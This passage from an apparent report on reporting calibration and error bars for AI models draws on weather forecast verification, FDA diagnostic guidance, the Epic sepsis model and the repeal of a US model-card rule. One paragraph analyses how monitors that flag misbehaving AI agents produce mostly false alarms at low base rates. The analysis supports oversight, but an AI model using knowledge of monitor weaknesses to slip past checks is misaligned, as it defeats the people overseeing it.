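Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score of the constant forecast)

Brier's ten forecasts had a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 55%, but ten forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster's skill. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) cites two studies by Murphy and Winkler with larger samples. The 1977 study found an average skill of about 31% for official forecasts. In the 1992 study, skill fell from 57% to 30% across three lead times in the cool half of the year, and from 37% to 21% in the warm half.

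AI testers could use the same measure. The model that attaches 69% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE but zero skill.

### Murphy's split of the score

*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Allan Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which can show why a forecaster did well or badly. A skill score doesn't show this. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain for each of ten days.

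| Stated chance | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.20 |

The Brier score is 2.20/10 = 0.22, and its three terms are

Reliability = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.02

Resolution = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04

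Uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Brier score = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22

This forecaster overstates the chance of rain on days that look wet. Forecasting 60% instead of 80% on those days would remove the reliability term, lower the score to 0.20 and raise the skill from 8% to 17%. Resolution is harder to improve. As Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistical correction can always fix reliability, but it can't distinguish between days with the same forecast.

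The Brier score's uncertainty term depends only on the weather. In a desert town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, far better than 0.22, without any skill. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the Brier score's decomposition to proper scoring rules in general, so AI testers who prefer another such rule could still report miscalibration and resolution separately.

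### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Bickel and Kim collected 169,163 rain forecasts for 42 American locations from The Weather Channel's website between November 2004 and January 2006. The company gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, but it rained only 5.5% of those times. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

Such an error matters to people who act on small risks. Someone who cancelled outdoor work whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeded 10% would have cancelled on every day with a 20% forecast, although it rained on only about 5.5% of those days. The error barely changes the Brier score. The 20% forecasts made up 28% of same-day forecasts, so their miscalibration added 0.28 × (0.20 − 0.055)² = 0.006 to a score of 0.095. An AI developer that published only a Brier score could hide an equally large error in one range of confidence.

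Bickel and Kim suspected that the company's software was responsible for the overstated chances of rain. Its meteorologists adjusted the probabilities indirectly, by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program altered the underlying figures to match. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. A popular alternative explanation, which Bickel and Kim didn't test, is that commercial forecasters overstate the chance of rain because viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

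The company's treatment of 50% is better evidence that it put presentation before accuracy. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the company deliberately avoided this figure because it believed people would take it to mean that the forecaster didn't know. In the 2004–06 data, its forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 50% chance only 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. Regional figures from Bickel and colleagues show that in the Southeast in 2008–10, rain followed just 39% of its 60% forecasts for eight days ahead. Avoiding 50% can explain at most ten points of that 21-point gap. The company's computers produced these overconfident long-range forecasts with little human intervention.

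The 2011 study covered 12.8 million forecasts from three providers. By then, The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain for the next day by about two percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 points in the earlier study. Averaged over all lead times, its forecasts were about a point too low. One of the company's meteorologists had helped with both studies, so the company knew about the earlier findings, but there is no evidence that it changed its forecasts because of them. The 2011 study left out same-day forecasts, which had the largest error in the earlier study.

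### Other forecasters' errors

The National Weather Service did better than The Weather Channel in the 2011 study, with a skill of 47% against 42% for next-day forecasts in the cool season. It was also ahead in the Northeast, where both forecast the same hours with the same lead time. But on average it understated the chance of rain by two to six points, depending on the season and lead time. Some of this may be because Bickel and colleagues counted every blank on the service's website as 0%. The website didn't display a 0% chance, but it usually didn't display 10% either. Testers of AI models must also decide how to count answers that come without a confidence figure.

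Most of the service's probabilities also failed their test for good calibration, but the test becomes very strict with so much data. If 25,000 forecasts gave a 40% chance of rain, the observed frequency of rain would have to fall within about 0.8 percentage points of 40% to pass. With enough forecasts, nearly any forecaster would fail, so the size of the gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency is more informative than a pass or a fail.

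The National Weather Service and The Weather Channel gave the chance of rain over a 12-hour period, while the third provider, CustomWeather, gave it over 24 hours. It rained in about 22% of the 12-hour periods and 31% of the 24-hour periods, so CustomWeather had the harder task, and comparing raw Brier scores would have been unfair to it.

Some commercial forecasters understate the chance of rain. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) found that rain followed about 12% of the 0% forecasts from two news outlets in Oklahoma City. For one outlet, rain followed 0% forecasts more often than 10% forecasts. The case for a general commercial incentive to overstate rain is therefore weak. Brooks and colleagues couldn't score some other forecasts because the presenters used phrases such as "kind of crummy" or "hopefully, rain", which give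 no probability. A risk verdict of "low" in an AI disclosure is hard to score for the same reason.

### The hurricane cone and its annual check

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and wind speed of each Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. Since 2002 it has drawn a cone on its maps to show where the storm's centre will probably go. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains the method. For each lead time, the NHC finds the radius that would have contained two-thirds of its forecast errors over the past five years. It then draws a circle of that size around each forecast position and joins the circles.

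| Lead time | Radius of the 2026 Atlantic circle (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 39 |
| 2 days | 62 |
| 3 days | 95 |
| 4 days | 134 |
| 5 days | 200 |

If the method works, a storm's centre should lie outside the circle about a third of the time. The cone depends on the forecasters' record rather than on how confident they feel, and it shrinks as they improve. Its weakness is that every storm in a season gets the same circles, however predictable its path. In 2026 the National Hurricane Center also began testing a cone that uses ellipses to separate errors in speed from errors in direction and raises coverage from 67% to 90%, according to Ocean News' *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics*. If errors were normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, raising coverage this much would make a circle about 45% wider.

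OpenAI could set the width of ranges for its misbehaviour forecasts in the same way, from the errors of earlier ones.

After each season, the National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts against its best estimate of where each storm went. It scores the original forecast even if it issued a special update before the next regular one, so late corrections don't improve the score. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 March 2026, gives the results for 2025, including those for 664 Atlantic forecasts of whether an area of disturbed weather would become a tropical cyclone. These forecasts gave probabilities in steps of 10%. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, although cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated probability was 70% to 90%. The center had found the same small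 bias in 936 forecasts the year before, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In 2025, the seven-day forecasts were too low when they gave a probability of 10% to 30%.

The National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts against its best estimate of each storm's path, which involves some subjective smoothing. Outsiders can check the results, however, because the center publishes a database of individual errors going back to 1970. The Met Office's yearly check, *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, instead uses the positions that warning centres reported at the time, and notes that switching to the later best estimates usually makes only minor differences to a season's average errors.

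### Which norms bind forecasters

The center chooses its own method for drawing the cone and can change it, as the 2026 trial shows. Its accuracy targets have a legal basis in the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires federal agencies to set goals and report on them. For 2025, the center aimed for an average error of 52 nautical miles in Atlantic storm positions two days ahead, and 10 knots in wind speeds. It missed both targets, with average errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots.

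Whether forecasters meet a fixed limit on error, such as the wind target, depends on how hard the storms are to forecast as well as on the forecasters' skill. The average wind error was 37% above the previous five-year mean because an unusually large share of the forecasts were for storms that strengthened rapidly. The error of a simple statistical baseline, which uses past storms and ignores the current state of the atmosphere, was 40% higher than usual. Measured against that baseline, the forecasters' skill rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. A legal limit on a model's Brier score would have the same flaw, and a developer could meet it more easily by choosing simpler questions.

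The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, sets standard verification methods for national centres that run global forecasts. The centres also exchange scores for their ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. If 30 of 100 runs produce rain, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of it. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists suitable methods for each type of forecast. It includes probabilistic methods for a stated chance of rain, but not for a worded five-day outlook.

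These norms apply to public bodies and do not require The Weather Channel to archive its forecasts, use the same 12-hour period as the National Weather Service or publish its scores. Bickel and Kim had to copy its forecasts from the website every day because nobody archived them. They could still calculate its calibration because the rainfall records were public. A decade earlier, Brooks and colleagues described information on the quality of public forecasts as "difficult, if not impossible, to obtain".

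### AI ensembles

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its routine forecasting for the first time. It scored an ensemble from Google DeepMind, its own forecasts and conventional models on the same storms and times. The table gives the average position error in nautical miles.

| Lead time | Official, Atlantic | Google DeepMind, Atlantic | Official, eastern Pacific | Google DeepMind, eastern Pacific |
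|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The AI ensemble was more accurate in five of these six comparisons. The five-day averages are the least certain because they are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, which came before the ensemble was available.

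The center scored only the ensemble's average path, so the table doesn't test its probabilities. An ensemble could have an accurate average path and still be badly overconfident because its individual paths lie too close together. Meteorologists can check for this with the Brier score for yes-or-no events, or with the continuous ranked probability score, which does the same for quantities such as wind speed. Both scores work unchanged for AI ensembles. If the center keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish its results for the 2026 season in spring 2027.

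### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Weather services can keep calibration records because they forecast often, soon learn the outcome, largely agree on what counts as an outcome, and keep public archives. Language-model answers meet some of these conditions, but a developer's judgments about catastrophic risk meet hardly any.

| Condition | Rain and storm forecasts | Language-model answers | Catastrophic-risk verdicts |
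|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent forecasts | Several a day | Thousands in one test | A few a year |
| Quick outcomes | Within days | At once with an answer key, often never in ordinary use | Possibly never |
| Undisputed outcomes | Mostly | For short factual questions, apart from errors in the key | Causes may be disputed |
| Shared definitions | Mostly, though forecast periods differ | Few, even for "hallucination rate" | None for words such as "low" |
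| Public archives | Official forecasts, but not all commercial ones | Some public tests, few records of confidence | Published verdicts, often with redacted evidence |

Developers of language models could supply the missing definitions themselves, much as forecasters agree on how much rain counts as a wet day. Choosing the questions is harder, because a developer picks its own test and a model can memorise the answers to a public one. The National Hurricane Center avoids both problems because it has to forecast whatever storms arrive, and nobody knows in advance what they will do. A calibration record for chatbots would therefore need new questions that resemble what users ask, and an outside body might have to write them.

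Even with better definitions and archives, estimates of catastrophic risk would be hard to check against outcomes. Suppose that one developer puts the yearly risk from its models at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of ten such years is 99% if the true yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and 90% if it is 1 in 100, so the record would only slightly favour the lower estimate. Yet the developer with the lower estimate would have the better Brier score in every year without a catastrophe, even if its estimate was much too low.

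Hurricane forecasters have a way of scoring rare events, but it depends on those events happening. Rapid strengthening accounted for only about 10% of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025, so a forecaster who never predicted it would usually be right. The center therefore uses a measure that leaves out the uneventful cases:

Critical success index = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + missed events + false alarms)

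The Atlantic had 23 such episodes that year, enough to begin to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Developers could score predictions of less serious AI incidents in the same way. A good record would be some evidence of sound judgement, but it might not carry over to catastrophes, which might have quite different causes.

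## Diagnostic tests and hospital prediction software

Weather forecasters built their calibration records mostly out of professional habit. Makers of medical tests often have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell them, and much of what the regulator asks for concerns the uncertainty of the tests' accuracy figures. American hospitals have also recently had something close to a compulsory model card. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of health-record software to describe the prediction tools they supply. The government finalised the rule's repeal in October 2026.

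### What the FDA asks of a diagnostic test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic tests before they go on sale. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests with a yes-or-no result, such as a swab that is positive or negative for an infection. Two figures describe how accurate such a test is:

Sensitivity = people with the condition who test positive ÷ all people with the condition

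Specificity = people without the condition who test negative ÷ all people without the condition

The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity reported together, because a test that came out positive for everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. It recommends giving each figure with a 95% confidence interval, and as both a fraction and a percentage, for example 490/500 and 98.0%. Adding just the fraction would improve many AI system cards, because readers could calculate the interval from it.

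The manufacturer should also describe the people the test is meant for, the people in the study, and the reference standard, which is the best available method of determining who has the condition and serves as the equivalent of the answer key in an AI test. It should report results separately for each clinical site and for relevant groups of patients. It should also account for everyone, including people it planned to test but didn't and those it left out of the analysis.

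The FDA took many of its terms from STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist for research articles first published in 2003. The 30 items in the 2015 version include how the researchers chose the sample size, how they handled missing or unclear results, and how precise their estimates are. STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests of AI models, has similar aims. Many medical journals ask authors to follow STARD, but nobody can block a system card's publication because its developer ignored STREAM.

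The FDA's guidance is not binding either. In it, "should" means recommended but not required, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. Manufacturers still have a strong reason to follow the guidance, because the FDA decides whether they can sell the test.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease.

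| | Have the disease | Don't have it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Test negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease, or about 15%. This share is the positive predictive value. With prevalence for the share of people who have the disease,

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

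If the clinic used the same test only on patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease, and 20% of them had it, the positive predictive value would be 82%.

Suppose the clinic's software reported every positive result as an "82% chance of disease". Among the suspected patients, it would be perfectly calibrated. If another clinic used it to screen the general population, its stated probability would be about 66 percentage points too high. A calibration figure, like an accuracy figure, therefore applies to the population in which it was measured. A language model that was well calibrated on medical exam questions could likewise be overconfident in use if the conditions its users asked about were much rarer than those in the exam.

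The arithmetic also applies to the monitors that developers use to catch misbehaving AI agents. If one task in 1,000 involved serious misbehaviour, and a monitor had the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A developer that reports how many flags its monitor raised should therefore also say how many of them people checked, and how many of those were correct.

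Sampling error can grow in the same way. If the manufacturer had measured specificity on 200 healthy people and 190 had tested negative, the 95% interval would run from about 91% to 97%. At a prevalence of 1%, that fairly narrow interval would mean the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 9% to 25%.

A test's sensitivity can itself vary with the patients tested. The FDA warns of spectrum bias, which arises when a study leaves out important kinds of patient. Some studies have compared very healthy people with severely ill ones and omitted the cases in between, which are usually harder to diagnose. If a test caught 98% of severe cases and 70% of early ones, a study of severe cases alone would report a sensitivity of 98%, but the figure would be 84% in a clinic where half the cases were early and half severe. OpenAI's latest factuality tests have the opposite bias because they use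 only conversations in which an earlier model had failed.

### When the answer key is unreliable

Often a manufacturer has no good reference standard and can only compare its test with an older, imperfect one. In that case, the FDA wants the manufacturer to report how often the two tests agree, separately for the older test's positive and negative results. It doesn't want the manufacturer to use the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

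AI developers are in the same position when they use one language model to grade another. For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had people check its grader's verdicts on factual claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. By the FDA's standards, this figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and a single overall rate is a poor measure of agreement. If people found errors in 5% of claims, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with them 95% of the time. Readers would learn more from separate agreement rates for the claims people marked wrong and the claims they marked right.

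OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements, which statisticians call discrepant resolution. This is attractive because reviewers can skip the agreements, which make up most of the cases. The FDA accepts that the practice can show which of two methods is right more often, provided the final check is a true reference standard. It can't show how much more often, and the agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by checking disagreements alone.

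Meyer and colleagues' correction of their trivia scores is open to a similar objection, because they reread only the answers the program had marked wrong. Suppose a program marks 860 of 1,000 answers right and 140 wrong, and a person who rereads the 140 finds that 50 were right. The corrected accuracy is 91.0%. But if 3% of the 860 were actually wrong, the true accuracy would be about 88.4%. Rereading a random 200 of the 860 would turn up around six errors, enough to show that the corrected score was too high. The FDA likewise insists on checking at least some of the cases where the two methods agreed.

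Unclear results in diagnostic testing pose the same problem as abstentions in AI testing. The FDA advises against discarding unclear results, because that will probably bias the estimates. One option it gives is to calculate the estimates twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. A tester could do the same for a model that gets 61 of 100 questions right, gets 19 wrong and abstains on 20. Its accuracy would be 61% if abstentions counted as errors and 81% if they counted as correct.

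### A difference that could be due to chance

A recent trial of AI in breast screening shows how medical researchers report a promising result that falls short of statistical significance. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups of almost equal size. Radiologists with AI support read the mammograms of one group, and two radiologists without AI support read those of the other.

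| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter most to the patient, since these are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers and colleagues reported that these cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

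The result was still useful because the researchers had set out to learn whether AI support was worse than standard screening. They had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% in these cancers would be acceptable. The upper end of the interval was 18%, so they could conclude that AI support was not worse by that standard, but not that it prevented any cancers from being missed.

The sensitivity figures look more impressive than this. Sensitivity here is the share of all the cancers in the table that screening found. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Even if the number appearing later had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have caused no symptoms before the next screening, or none at all. A developer that published only the sensitivity would have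 reported a true figure but given too favourable a picture.

Frontier developers make this kind of comparison whenever they describe a new model as no more dangerous than the last one. The European Code of Practice does not set an acceptable margin, whereas medical researchers have to choose one before they see the results. A developer could also choose its margin in advance and then publish the whole interval, so that readers could check whether it fell within that margin.

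### Checklists for models that give probabilities

The FDA's 2007 guidance contains little about calibration because a positive or negative swab result isn't a probability. Prediction software often produces probabilities, such as a patient's 12% risk of a heart attack.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after sale. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient group. The draft includes an optional model card format for describing a device's intended use, data, performance and known limitations. The agency listed the final version among its priorities for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, but finalising it would not make the recommendations binding.

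TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 main items that Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is for researchers who study clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Researchers who follow it should specify how they evaluated performance, using measures such as discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness. They should report the results with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients.

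The AUROC measures discrimination, which here means how well a model ranks patients who will fall ill above those who won't. A model can discriminate well and still do harm through poor calibration. Suppose it ranks every patient correctly but reports double each one's true risk. A hospital with ten free beds could safely use it to choose the ten patients at greatest risk. But if the hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it would treat patients whose true risk was 12%, because the model would put them at 24%.

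*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes TeMLM-Card, a model card for language models that work on medical text. Imanov and colleagues consider single scores misleading in medicine, so the card requires a confidence interval for each main result. It encourages but does not require developers to report calibration when the model's output is a probability. For models that write text, it calls for an audit of errors instead, covering invented facts, omissions and summaries that could endanger a patient.

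The card also has to state which decisions the model may inform, which ones nobody should automate, and when the developer will retrain or recalibrate the model. In the accompanying form for training data, developers report what they measured, how they measured it and what they still don't know. Imanov and colleagues filled in the documents for a small model of about 100 million parameters, using 498,000 artificial patient notes. Their example shows that developers can complete the forms, but not whether the forms would help hospitals choose better models. They also say that models need validation on real clinical data before anyone uses them.

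### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, one of the largest American suppliers of health-record software, offered its customers a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although little about its accuracy was public. Epic had developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

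In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's hospital system. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64); 0.5 would be no better than chance. They also calculated how the model's alerts would have worked at a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

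| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one. That was still higher than the overall sepsis rate of just under 7%, but doctors recognised many of these patients without the model. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 stays.

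With so many patients, chance can't explain the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but Epic's figures weren't necessarily wrong. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis had begun, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, well inside Epic's range. A warning at that stage is often too late to help much, because staff may already have started treatment. Changing which scores were counted therefore moved the AUROC by 0.17, while the confidence interval was only 0.02 wide. The definition of sepsis can also matter. Wong and colleagues used criteria from public-health surveillance and Medicare, and another definition would have classified some patients differently.

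They also found the model poorly calibrated, so a hospital could not read its scores as percentage risks. A hospital with enough data on its own patients could have corrected the calibration, but the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. The objection has some force, but a hospital that had seen only an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 could not have known how much the model's performance depended on this tuning. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. An outside team needed access to thousands of patient records to measure the model's performance at Michigan, and the model may have done better or worse at other hospital systems.

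### A federal rule on prediction tools

The US government soon required developers to tell hospitals more about software that helps staff make decisions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that certifies health-record software, added the requirement in a rule known as HTI-1 (Federal Register, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them reported having it in 2021.

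The rule defined predictive tools broadly. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional association for health technology, quotes the definition as software built on models that "derive relationships from training or example data" and then produce an output. This covers sepsis alerts and would also cover a language model that recommends a treatment. From the start of 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine, these included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

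The list separated results on data from the same source as the training data from results on outside data. If no outside results were available, the software had to indicate that. A hospital considering the Epic model could have used this information. It would also have addressed NTIA's complaint that readers of AI documentation can't tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

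Like the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, HTI-1 did not prescribe a measure of performance. A developer could report an AUROC alone, with no confidence interval and nothing about calibration. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the duty applied only to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. A company that sold a similar tool directly to hospitals had no such duty.

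### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the whole list and the risk-management duty (HTI-5, Federal Register, 2025). It did so partly because President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and told agencies to review any rules that stemmed from it. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the list more than six months before the revoked order, but found that the two had similar aims. It also gave several reasons that concern disclosure itself.

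ONC's main reason was that nobody seemed to read the information. Software developers had reported that most clinical staff lacked the time or the technical background to use it. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed an item on the list. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect the information to help hospitals choose tools.

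This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The duties had been in force for less than a year, and hospitals have no reason to publish records of who opened which page of their software. The report about clinical staff came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to supply the information. The report is still plausible, and the rule's defenders largely accept it. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the information at the bedside, but argues that they were never its main readers. A hospital's purchasing, safety and AI committees could use it to decide whether to install a tool, and later to compare the results with the developer's promises.

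When ONC issued HTI-1, it also estimated that better information would lead hospitals to more accurate sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. In the Federal Register notice, it wrote that it had found no evidence of such benefits. They could hardly have appeared within one year, because a hospital would first have had to read the information, replace its model, and treat enough patients for anyone to measure a difference. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak test of the estimate, though nobody has shown that the estimate was right.

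The uneven coverage is a better argument against the requirements. Developers of certified software complained that they faced strict requirements while many other technology companies in the same market faced none. ONC replied that the law didn't give it the power to treat similar products alike. The unfairness was real, but lawmakers could also have removed it by extending the requirements to everyone.

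Finally, ONC argued that the duties were a burden and held back innovation. The health department expects the final version of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate doesn't separate out the cost of the model cards. It covers the whole rule, including the removal of many requirements unrelated to AI.

Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the duties as narrow, but also as some of the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the proposal, arguing that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule for those tools.

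ONC made concessions on other parts of the proposal. It had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that it had significantly scaled back its plans. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. However, ONC still removed the model-card duties. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October. As of early December 2026, the duties are still formally in force, but they end when the rule takes effect on 28 December.

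Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again with every model update. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably no one on staff who could repeat the study Wong and colleagues did in Michigan.

The post also urges hospitals to record how often staff overrule their software, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Of every 100 requests, then, reviewers approved 22 of the 38 that the software had not. Those 22 were not necessarily errors, because a cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person. If the software had also recorded a confidence level for each request, Medicare could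 tell whether the software had been cautious or wrong.

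## Arguments for and against a legal requirement

Once the HTI-1 duties end, American hospitals that want to know how well a prediction tool works will have to ask its supplier. Many economists would expect the better suppliers to volunteer the information. If the better developers of frontier models did the same, a law requiring them to report calibration and error bars would be unnecessary.

### Whether silence gives bad models away

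Suppose five developers sell models that are overconfident by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 28 points. Buyers know these five figures but not which model each belongs to. At first they assume that a developer that publishes nothing has a model with average overconfidence, which is 12 points. The developers at 2, 5 and 10 points look better if they publish, so they do. Buyers can then work out that the other two average 21.5 points, which gives the developer at 15 points a reason to publish as well. Once it does, buyers can infer that the remaining developer's model is overconfident by 28 points. Economists call this process unravelling.

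Without a legal requirement, all developers would publish their calibration error only under certain conditions. Buyers must revise what they assume about silent developers as others publish. If they kept assuming an error of 12 points, the two worst developers would never publish. The expense of publishing must also be small. If it hurt a developer as much as looking eight points worse, only the two best would publish. Buyers must also believe that silent developers have measured their models' calibration, and the published figures must be truthful and comparable.

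Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and colleagues blamed this failure for the scarcity of voluntary disclosure in real markets. A bank's purchasing department may be more suspicious than a player in a simple game, but ordinary users get little of the feedback that helped the players, because they seldom find out what a developer has withheld.

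The evidence from AI also counts against unravelling. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in the reports on nine model releases, whereas the theory predicts that nearly every developer would publish one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites an index that scores developers on dozens of kinds of disclosure, and the average score fell as commercial stakes grew.

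Popularity doesn't seem to produce better documentation either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on the platform Hugging Face. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. Counting keywords is a crude measure of documentation, but the cards clustered by developer, which suggests that company habits matter more than customers' demands.

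### Comparisons and flattering choices

Buyers who want to compare models face a lot of documentation that isn't directly comparable. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. They found that developers often run different tests, and that even when two report the same test, the version, tools or settings may differ. Such differences can have a large effect on scores. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations' published scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

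Independent testers can only test what they have access to, which weakens the usual reply that they can make the comparisons, as Artificial Analysis does. The research institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users, so outsiders may be testing a weaker version than the one the card describes.

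Even honest reports can contain mistakes that prevent others from replicating their results. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the reasoning setting it had reported for the model's best score on one test, from "max" to "high".

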